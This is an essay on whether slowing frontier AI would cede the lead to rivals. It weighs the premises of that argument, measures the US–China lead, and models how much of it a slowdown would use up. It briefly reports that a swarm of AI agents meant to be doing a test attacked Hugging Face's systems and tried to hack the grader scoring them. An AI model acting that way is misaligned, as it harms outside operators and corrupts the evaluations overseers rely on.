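# Slowing AI Development and the Risk of Ceding the Lead to Less Careful Rivals

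## The argument and the premises it needs

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. The best-known companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) are American, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. Frontier systems now write software, carry out long tasks on their own and help build their successors, and many researchers think these abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. This concern has led to calls for restraint, meaning any deliberate choice to develop or release AI more slowly than one could. Restraint can be a pause, in which developers stop training stronger systems for a time, or pacing, in which they continue below full speed so that safety work can keep up.

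A common objection to slowing AI development is that if a careful company or a democratic state slows down, a rival with weaker safety practices or worse values will not, and will overtake it and stay ahead. The lead (how far one developer or country is ahead, usually counted in months of progress) would pass to that rival, the dangerous systems would arrive anyway, and nobody would be safer. People who accept this objection tend to conclude that racing, which means developing at full speed because rivals might otherwise get ahead, is the lesser evil.

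### The company version and the state version

Companies make the argument about each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states it clearly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, no longer commits the company to carrying out the full set of safety measures on its own. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen,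 and said only that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

The state version of the argument replaces companies with countries. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. He wants companies to take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. But in the passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow only by as much as the lead that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow by more, he writes, the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

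American officials go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). On September 8, 2026, he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Five days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and President Trump said that "who wins AI wins" (both in TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

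These are different claims, though people often confuse them. Amodei thinks a country that is several months ahead can spend some of those months on safety. Bessent and Trump speak of the lead as something to keep, and leave no room for using any of it this way. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Judging by the policies on offer, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better, which would mean that no lead is large enough to justify slowing down.

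Together, the company and state versions also leave companies and legislators each relying on the other to act. Johnson did not object to companies choosing to slow down, but he opposed Congress making them do it. The companies do not want to go first. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back, yet each does better by pressing on whatever the other does. Amodei adds that some of the coordination needed to escape it is legally difficult without government support.

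### From the pause letter to the calls for pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technological risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Some critics replied that no realistic pause would be international, because every country stood to gain by refusing to sign or by signing and cheating, and that research would move to places with looser rules. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. Amodei objected to the timing. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra months,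 and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, made a stronger version of the race argument, holding that a lead could turn into decisive military superiority. Politicians of both American parties soon warned about falling behind China, and Lawfare recounts that lobbyists used the same warning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

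By 2026 part of the industry had become more open to slowing down. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, the Institute for Progress reports. The same summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents that was supposed to be working on a test attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote afterward, saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In his essay of September 12, Amodei returned to the question he had asked about the 2023 letter and gave a different answer. He argued that current models give safety researchers a lot to study,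 and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Who has asked anyone to stop alone?

Much of the objection's force comes from imagining that one side stops while the other continues. Scott Alexander satirizes this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes talks with China about a pause that both sides could monitor and enforce, and an opponent answers each sentence as though the proposal were for America to pause alone. The supporter suggests better objections, that China might refuse, that it might sign and then cheat, or that a pause might sacrifice too many benefits, but the opponent takes up none of them.

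The dialogue supports its complaint with quotations. PauseAI, which Alexander calls the biggest activist group in the area, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" and wants China among the signatories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt, not for one's own country to fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. Three quotations can't establish what the whole movement wants, but the employees' letter of July 2026 fits the pattern. So does an Anthropic plan that, according to the account from Fudan University, would have had the leading laboratories slow or pause training together.

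If the pause is joint, the objection must instead be that the rival would sign and then secretly continue. This is a claim about verification, and the answer to it would be inspectors and monitored data centres.

But Alexander's point applies to less of the debate than it would have in 2023, because some proposals of 2026 ask one side to move first. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers have shared safety standards. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits among themselves, and does not make this conditional on an agreement with Beijing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and later extend it abroad. The objection applies to these proposals, and whether it succeeds depends on what must be true for moving first to cede the lead.

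### Five premises

Both versions of the argument need all of the following:

1. Rivals will not slow down too.
2. The slowdown uses up the lead.
3. Whoever loses the lead does not regain it.
4. The new leader is less careful than the old one, or has worse values.
5. The harm from this change of leader outweighs the risk of catastrophe that slowing down would have avoided, where a catastrophe is a disaster from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, that nobody can repair afterwards.

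Each can be false while the others are true.

Bessent treats the first premise as a plain fact, but the evidence for it is weaker than he implies. Martin notes that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. That agreement is only words so far, but it isn't what one would expect from rivals bent on exploiting any hesitation. Beijing rejected Amodei's plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. However, the plan also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so the rejection is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer on other terms. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference that China will never let any country achieve AI dominance (NDTV Profit). His remark could be a vow to race, but it could equally be a prediction of what China does when America races,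 which leaves open what it does when America doesn't.

On the second premise, a three-month slowdown shortens the lead by three months only if the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project argues that pacing in the United States would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models. American models matter to Chinese developers partly because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. US agencies said in September 2026 that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems, according to The Straits Times. To the extent that followers rely on the leader's work, slowing the leader slows them too. Even if followers kept their pace, a slowdown shorter than the lead would preserve part of it.

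On the third premise, the two sides picture a lead very differently. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead accumulates. He expects automated labour to set off an industrial explosion, with growth that may reach tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, the economies of the leading countries would dwarf the rest, and a country that had fallen behind would stay behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, instead imagines an American company releasing the best model in September and a Chinese company releasing a better one in October. If leadership changes hands like that, losing it for a season would mean losing revenue and some influence. He also asks which kind of lead matters, since one country may have the strongest model while the other has the robots, the factories and the energy. The premise holds only if the advantage is both durable and general enough to matter, and having the top-ranked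 model guarantees neither.

Amodei gives two grounds for the fourth premise in a passage Bauschard quotes. The first is that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that even if those projects escaped the risks, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The second ground concerns the power of an authoritarian state, so it mostly doesn't apply to the company version of the argument, where the rival is an American laboratory that answers to the same government and courts. The company version therefore rests on differences in safety practice. These may be real, but the present leader is not necessarily the careful one. The Hugging Face attack came from a leading American developer, and Amodei says that similar though less severe incidents have happened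 across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The fifth premise is a comparison, and it can be false even if the earlier premises are true. A world in which the wrong party leads may be very bad and still be better than one in which the right party built something it could not control. Whatever makes losing the race more dangerous also tends to make it more dangerous to win with an AI that the winner can't control. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

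Since the first four premises describe a chain of events, their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the whole sequence is more likely to fail than not, even though each step is likely. A 41% chance of a permanent loss could still be ample reason to keep going, so this does not refute the argument. The premises are also related, because a rival that ignores every call to slow down is more likely to have weak protections. The later premises may therefore need higher probabilities than they would get if judged alone.

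Which premise fails also matters. If rivals slow down as well, nobody loses a lead. If the original leader regains the lead, the loss is temporary. If the new leader is as careful as the old one, the loss is a commercial or national disappointment but hardly a safety problem. Someone judging a real case does better to ask which premise is weakest there than whether "the China argument" is right.

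### Irreversible costs on both sides

The third and fifth premises both depend on irreversibility. A loss is irreversible when no later decision can feasibly undo it. Felling an ancient forest is irreversible, while delaying a product by a month usually isn't, because the company can hire more people to make up the time.

Such losses deserve more weight than their average size suggests, as the forest example shows. Suppose felling the forest now brings in 10, while leaving it standing will prove to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and the town will find out which in a year. Felling now is slightly better than committing to keep the forest, which is worth 9 on average, but waiting a year is better than either. If the forest turns out to be worthless, the town fells it then and gets 9, having lost 1 to the delay. If it turns out to be worth 18, the town keeps it. Waiting is therefore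 worth half of 9 plus half of 18, which is 13.5. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. An irreversible step destroys this value, which is greater when the outcome is more uncertain.

This reasoning holds only if one learns something while waiting and the waiting does no irreversible damage. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter was in effect that the first condition did not hold. The second is harder to meet for AI. If a lost lead cannot be regained, slowing down can permanently close off options, just as felling the forest does. A catastrophe would also do so, by definition. The advice to keep one's options open settles many other cases in favour of caution, but it does not decide between slowing and racing here, because both risk irreversible loss.

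Much of the public argument considers only one of these risks. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" is about irreversibility and may be right as far as it goes, but it leaves out the other risk. Advocates of a pause do the opposite when they treat a lost lead as a matter of pride or profit. Fist, Khan and colleagues try to consider both in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any intervention to target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms, without putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage. They remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

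The two risks are somewhat asymmetric. A slowdown can be made in small steps. A government or company can hold back for a month, look at what its followers have done, and speed up again if the gap is closing faster than expected. A developer going at full speed gets no such regular warnings, although it may be lucky enough to be warned by an accident that does little damage, as happened in July 2026. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in that accident could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

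Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors, complicates this. Once it is well under way, a gap of a few months may widen faster than a follower can close it, so a developer that slows down then could permanently lose a lead it could have regained a year earlier. But extra time would also be most useful for safety at about this point, because researchers would have the most to learn from the systems they were studying and a mistake would do the most harm.

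## Measuring how large the lead is

How much room a developer or country has to slow down depends partly on how far ahead it is, but people often measure that distance in different ways. Some count the months a trailing developer or country takes to match the leader's test scores. Others compare compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI) or how much AI each side has in use. For the United States and China, the figures range from a lead of four months to an advantage of fifty to one.

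### Months between equal scores

Discussions of the lead usually start with an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago the best American model was at that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months. That was the largest gap between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the smallest was four months.

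A gap calculated this way grows by one day every day until a new Chinese model shrinks it, so it will be small just after a strong Chinese release, which is when much of the press coverage appears. When the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM 5.2 in June 2026, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* noted that a comparable Western model had come out about four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose work includes testing how well models can hack, put GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The fall is probably due partly to real catching up and partly to timing. By late 2026 the gap looked larger again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may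 fall behind* cites an Epoch assessment that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could widen to nine.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Depending on the test, one could cite Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as proof that China had drawn level or that it hadn't. K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026. By scaling01's (2026) count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that a joint American and British assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

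Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are secret, according to Hindustan Times. An American government study in May 2026 found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. The private tests deserve more weight here because they measure whether an ability carries over to problems that the developer hasn't seen.

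Epoch also dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models unreleased for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Its article adds two months to account for this, which would bring Epoch's average to nine months. The two months are one writer's estimate, and the true figure must vary with what the American companies are holding back.

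Some people estimate China's lag from that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, compared with three months in its earlier count. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But American companies publish open-weight models too. The best open-weight model is at least as good as the best Chinese one, so the open-weight lag is more like a lower limit on China's lag than an estimate of it.

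Epoch puts the same open-weight lag at eight points on its index, which doesn't obviously match four months. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points are nearly seven months of progress. One reason for the mismatch is that a big release by the leader widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes. The lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone planning a slowdown also needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is a separate question.

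### What the compute ratios count

Test scores describe the models that already exist, while compute says more about how fast each side can build the next ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress puts it at 16 to 1. Other ratios come from an Epoch tally that Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and from a post on cloud computing, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

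| US to China | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
| 5 to 1 | Computing clusters located in each country, May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Over 7 to 1 | New computing power each country received, 2022 to June 2026 | Banyan Hill |
| 9 to 1 | The AI compute of each country | Parrack |
| 16 to 1 | The top laboratories of each country, including chips that Chinese ones rent abroad | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk |
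| Over 20 to 1 | Compute that each country owns, projected for 2026 | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

Parrack's 9 to 1 ratio compares countries, while the Institute's 16 to 1 compares laboratories. The Institute's ratio is probably higher because most AI compute is not used to build frontier models. Epoch AI finds that frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's total, so a ratio between laboratories can differ substantially from a ratio between their countries. The Institute's inclusion of rented chips can't explain the higher ratio, since it adds to the Chinese side and so lowers the ratio. People who repeat the 16 to 1 figure often misstate what it measures. 80,000 Hours applies it to the United States as a whole, and Heffernan calls it an advantage in training compute.

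The 16 to 1 ratio is harder to reconcile with Parrack's figure of 3.5 to 1 for a single pair of laboratories. The two would be consistent if the American group contained several times as many large laboratories as the Chinese one, or if Parrack and the Institute counted different uses of the chips. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 16 to 1 is not a reliable figure for any one American company's advantage.

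All these ratios also depend on how one counts chips that are hard to trace. Epoch AI assigns chips to China if a company based there bought them, wherever they are, and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the low end of its separate smuggling estimate at 290,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include all the chips that China bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. Its total is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. A second estimate, based on what Chinese models would need for training and use, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch thinks manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate would give China about 14% of that total, compared with under 10% in the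 tally that Banyan Hill reports.

The size of the lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch built that tally from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China received about 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average and provided about half that share of the computing power. A politician who wants China to look close can therefore cite its share of chips instead of its share of computing power.

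### From compute to months

According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress estimates from past growth in capabilities with compute that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about half that, and the Institute thinks distillation accounts for the missing 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours says the effect is like giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

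A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months of lead. If the Chinese laboratories had four times as many chips, their disadvantage would shrink to 4 to 1, or two doublings, which is 6.5 months. At the same rate, Parrack's 9 to 1 would be a lead of a little over ten months. Although 16 is nearly twice 9, using one ratio instead of the other therefore changes the lead by less than three months.

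The 13-month figure is much less certain than the seven-month one. Epoch's seven months come from comparing real models, whereas the 13 months describe a Chinese AI industry that doesn't learn from the American one, which nobody has observed. The Institute had little evidence for estimating the effect of distillation, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress on Chinese AI, argues that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress and points to real innovations in efficiency. If Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip, part of the 6.5 months that the Institute attributes to distillation is their own work. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find more such improvements. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American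 AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute's view.

The main estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Publicly available American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese models on average, or perhaps nine months if unreleased models are included. Particular Chinese models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind. China might be thirteen months behind if it had to rely on its own compute, so that figure does not describe the present gap. The next section considers how far a slowdown would move China from one figure towards the other.

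Some also say that America is years ahead in compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes about 22 months. A 9-to-1 lead in compute can therefore represent nearly two years of growth in chip supply but only ten months of progress in capability.

### How much AI each side can run

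A country can match a rival's test scores with one good model and still be unable to run that model for many people. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than a single training run, because a developer can gather its best chips in one place for a single run. Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose to the top of leaderboards in July 2025, but within days the company acknowledged complaints that the model was slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

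Parrack thinks this is the main American advantage. Even if Chinese models were just as good, he argues, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. That figure may be too low, because Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell family, are much better at running AI agents than their raw arithmetic speed would suggest, and American rules bar their sale to Chinese customers. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while raw arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold, a difference that *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes mainly to Blackwell. Chinese companies can rent these chips abroad, though, and nobody knows how many they rent.

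Capacity differs from use, and the lead in use depends on whether one measures text processed or revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that seven of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were Chinese. But closed models took 96% of OpenRouter revenue between May and September 2025, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Since anyone can host an open-weight model, a popular Chinese model may well be running on American chips for an American customer.

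### Why a company's lead is shorter

Every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but the top place changed hands between companies at least three times in the 14 months to November 2025. OpenAI led Epoch's list of record-setting models for a little over 28 weeks, from September 12, 2024, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it on March 31, 2025. Google kept the record for 16 days before OpenAI took it back with o3. In November 2025 Google was ahead again with Gemini 3 Pro, about 15 weeks after the release of GPT-5.

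A company can hold the record for 28 weeks while being much less than 28 weeks ahead of its rivals. The gaps between record scores were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the previous record by two points, and o3 beat Gemini by 2.4. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about seven and nine weeks of progress. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models overlap so much that GPT-5.2 could be the one ahead.

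Unreleased models make leads even harder to measure. ChinaTalk allows two months for them, which is a modest correction to a national lead of seven months but as long as a typical company's whole lead. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell which American company is in front. A company that slows down by six months on its own should expect to lose first place, but the United States might not, because its lead is that of its best company.

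### The lead that nobody has named

Better measurement would help only if someone had decided how large a lead is enough. Qian's impression is that nobody in Washington has, and the way officials use the numbers supports it. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts".

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has come closest to naming a threshold. He proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. On Parrack's ratio, China has about 11%, just above that cap. But the proposal is only a limit on China, and includes no claim that America could slow down once China was under it.

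Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Americans keep finding new reasons to believe that China is about to catch up, even though the benchmarks consistently show it behind. Of the six reasons she lists, three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three concern outputs (commercialization, the use of open-weight models, and AI's diffusion through the economy).

Frontier capability depends partly on talent. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites a less encouraging figure from Stanford: the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. These figures can both be true, since Qian's counts researchers who stay and Stanford's counts those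 who arrive. Fewer arrivals would do little damage during a slowdown of several months, the case Qian considers, but could matter a lot over several years.

Electricity matters at the frontier only if there are chips to use it. China generates about twice as much as the United States and in 2025 added ten times as much new capacity, but it lacks enough advanced chips to use that power. If Chinese factories learned to make enough of them, or export controls failed, the spare power would quickly become valuable. Data seems the weakest of the six. Laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. More of the recent progress comes from the specialized training that follows, and Qian says China's data industry for that training is still at an early stage.

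Commercialization matters because revenue pays for chips, and the evidence here favours America. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan notes, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese open-weight models are popular largely because of their low price. Their popularity gives China influence over what developers build on, but it doesn't show that the models are at the frontier.

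Qian's argument is weakest on diffusion, meaning how widely AI is used. Diffusion is a poor guide to who has the best model, but economic and military strength come from using AI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and robots. A country that is seven months behind but uses its models more widely could gain more from them, so the worry about diffusion is not just a mistake about benchmarks. It is still a poor argument for racing. If the danger is that China makes better use of its models, the remedy is for America to use its own models better, which it can do while developing new ones more slowly.

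A sufficient lead can be defined as one larger than a planned slowdown would use up, with enough left over to cover the error in measuring it. Some will want a further reserve, but they can say how large it should be and why.

### How to state a lead

Someone who has to judge a real case can require four things of any claim about a lead:

1. **The measure.** Months between scores suit the question of who will first build a system with some dangerous ability. Compute is better for judging who will progress faster from here, and deployment for judging economic or military weight.
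2. **The parties.** The claim should say whether it compares countries, groups of laboratories or two single companies, and on whose side it puts rented chips.
3. **The date.** This includes how recently each side released a major model, since a new release can move the gap by months in a day.
4. **The error.** A range is better than a single number, along with what would push the true value towards either end.

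Epoch estimated that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. Including private tests and unreleased American models could raise the estimated gap between the United States and China to about ten months, and a strong Chinese release could cut it to four. The same assessment for Google and OpenAI at the end of 2025 gives Google a seven-week lead, but the margin of error is large enough that OpenAI may have been ahead.

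## Estimating how much of the lead a slowdown would use up

People who fear that slowing down would cede the lead usually assume that the rival would keep its current pace. Under that assumption, let s be the fraction of full speed at which the leader runs, so that s is 1 for racing and 0 for a complete stop. Each month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes s months, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s months. Epoch AI puts the average lead of American models over Chinese ones at seven months. That lead would last seven months under a complete stop and 14 months at half speed.

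But followers make some of their progress by copying, buying or learning what the leader has already worked out. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the racing cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Let d be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. When the leader slows, that share slows with it, and the follower's speed drops from 1 to (1 − d) + ds. Subtracting the leader's own speed, s, gives the monthly loss of lead:

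(1 − s)(1 − d)

If d is 0.5, running at half speed shrinks the lead by a quarter of a month each month, so the seven-month lead lasts 28 months. Six months at half speed would use up a month and a half of the lead, compared with three months if the follower did everything for itself.

### Where the formula breaks

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured d and 0.5 is a convenient guess. The formula also leaves out the backlog. A follower that is seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to copy, and that work stays available when the leader slows down. In the worst case, the follower keeps copying at full pace until it catches up, so drafting does nothing to protect the lead, which again lasts 14 months instead of 28.

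The answer is probably in between, because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose drafting supplies half of the follower's progress when it is seven months behind, and proportionally less as the gap narrows. The table shows how long a seven-month lead would last on each assumption.

| Leader's speed | No drafting | Drafting always supplies half | Drafting fades as the gap narrows |
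|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 14 months | About 10 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months | About 1 month of lead remains after 28 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 28 months | 56 months | The lead settles at 3.5 months |

If drafting fades in this way, a mild slowdown uses up part of the lead, and then the gap holds steady. If the leader slows to three-quarter speed, the follower closes to 3.5 months behind. At that distance it gets half as much help as before, so it also moves at three-quarter speed. A complete stop is much worse, because the follower keeps moving even with nobody to copy.

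Epoch's seven-month figure is what scaling01 calls a backward-looking gap. The formula should use the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Estimating that time requires forecasts of chips, talent and money. A follower might also respond to a slowdown by investing more, and so exceed its old pace.

The results are worse for a single company. A leading American company is often only about two months ahead of its nearest American rival, and that rival has plenty of chips and does its own frontier research, so d is probably small. A complete stop would use up such a lead in about two months, and working at half speed would use it up in about four. A company that slowed alone also couldn't expect to slow the Chinese laboratories much, since they could copy whichever American company hadn't slowed. The protection from drafting depends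 on the leading companies slowing together.

### How followers draft

Distillation is the best-documented form of drafting, and it has become more valuable as training methods have changed. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, which takes a lot of compute. A follower can skip much of this search by training on solutions the stronger model has already found. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

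A follower can also target particular skills through the questions it asks and how many it asks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Chinese developers seem to have done this with agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of those exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

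Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, however, and the developer still needs its own computing power. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. But much of that use preserves selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems.

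Followers also save money by waiting. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Sellers often offer the same material to more buyers some months later, at a much lower price. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else. Followers would still have this advantage even if the leader had perfect defences against distillation.

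Ideas spread through published papers, blog posts and conversations between researchers. A follower learns which techniques work and which projects are worth attempting. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source familiar with the situation who said that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. If American companies slowed down but kept publishing, followers would get fewer new ideas from them but could still use the old ones.

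Theft is different because it can transfer much of the lead at once. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model and doesn't need to imitate it. Parrack argues that the American lead is largely an illusion as long as other states can steal it, and that the laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state attacker. No value of d accounts for this danger, which also exists at full speed. Parrack sees the danger as a reason for pacing, because it would give the laboratories time to improve their security. Pacing would help only if they used the time to do this.

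### How much China depends on it

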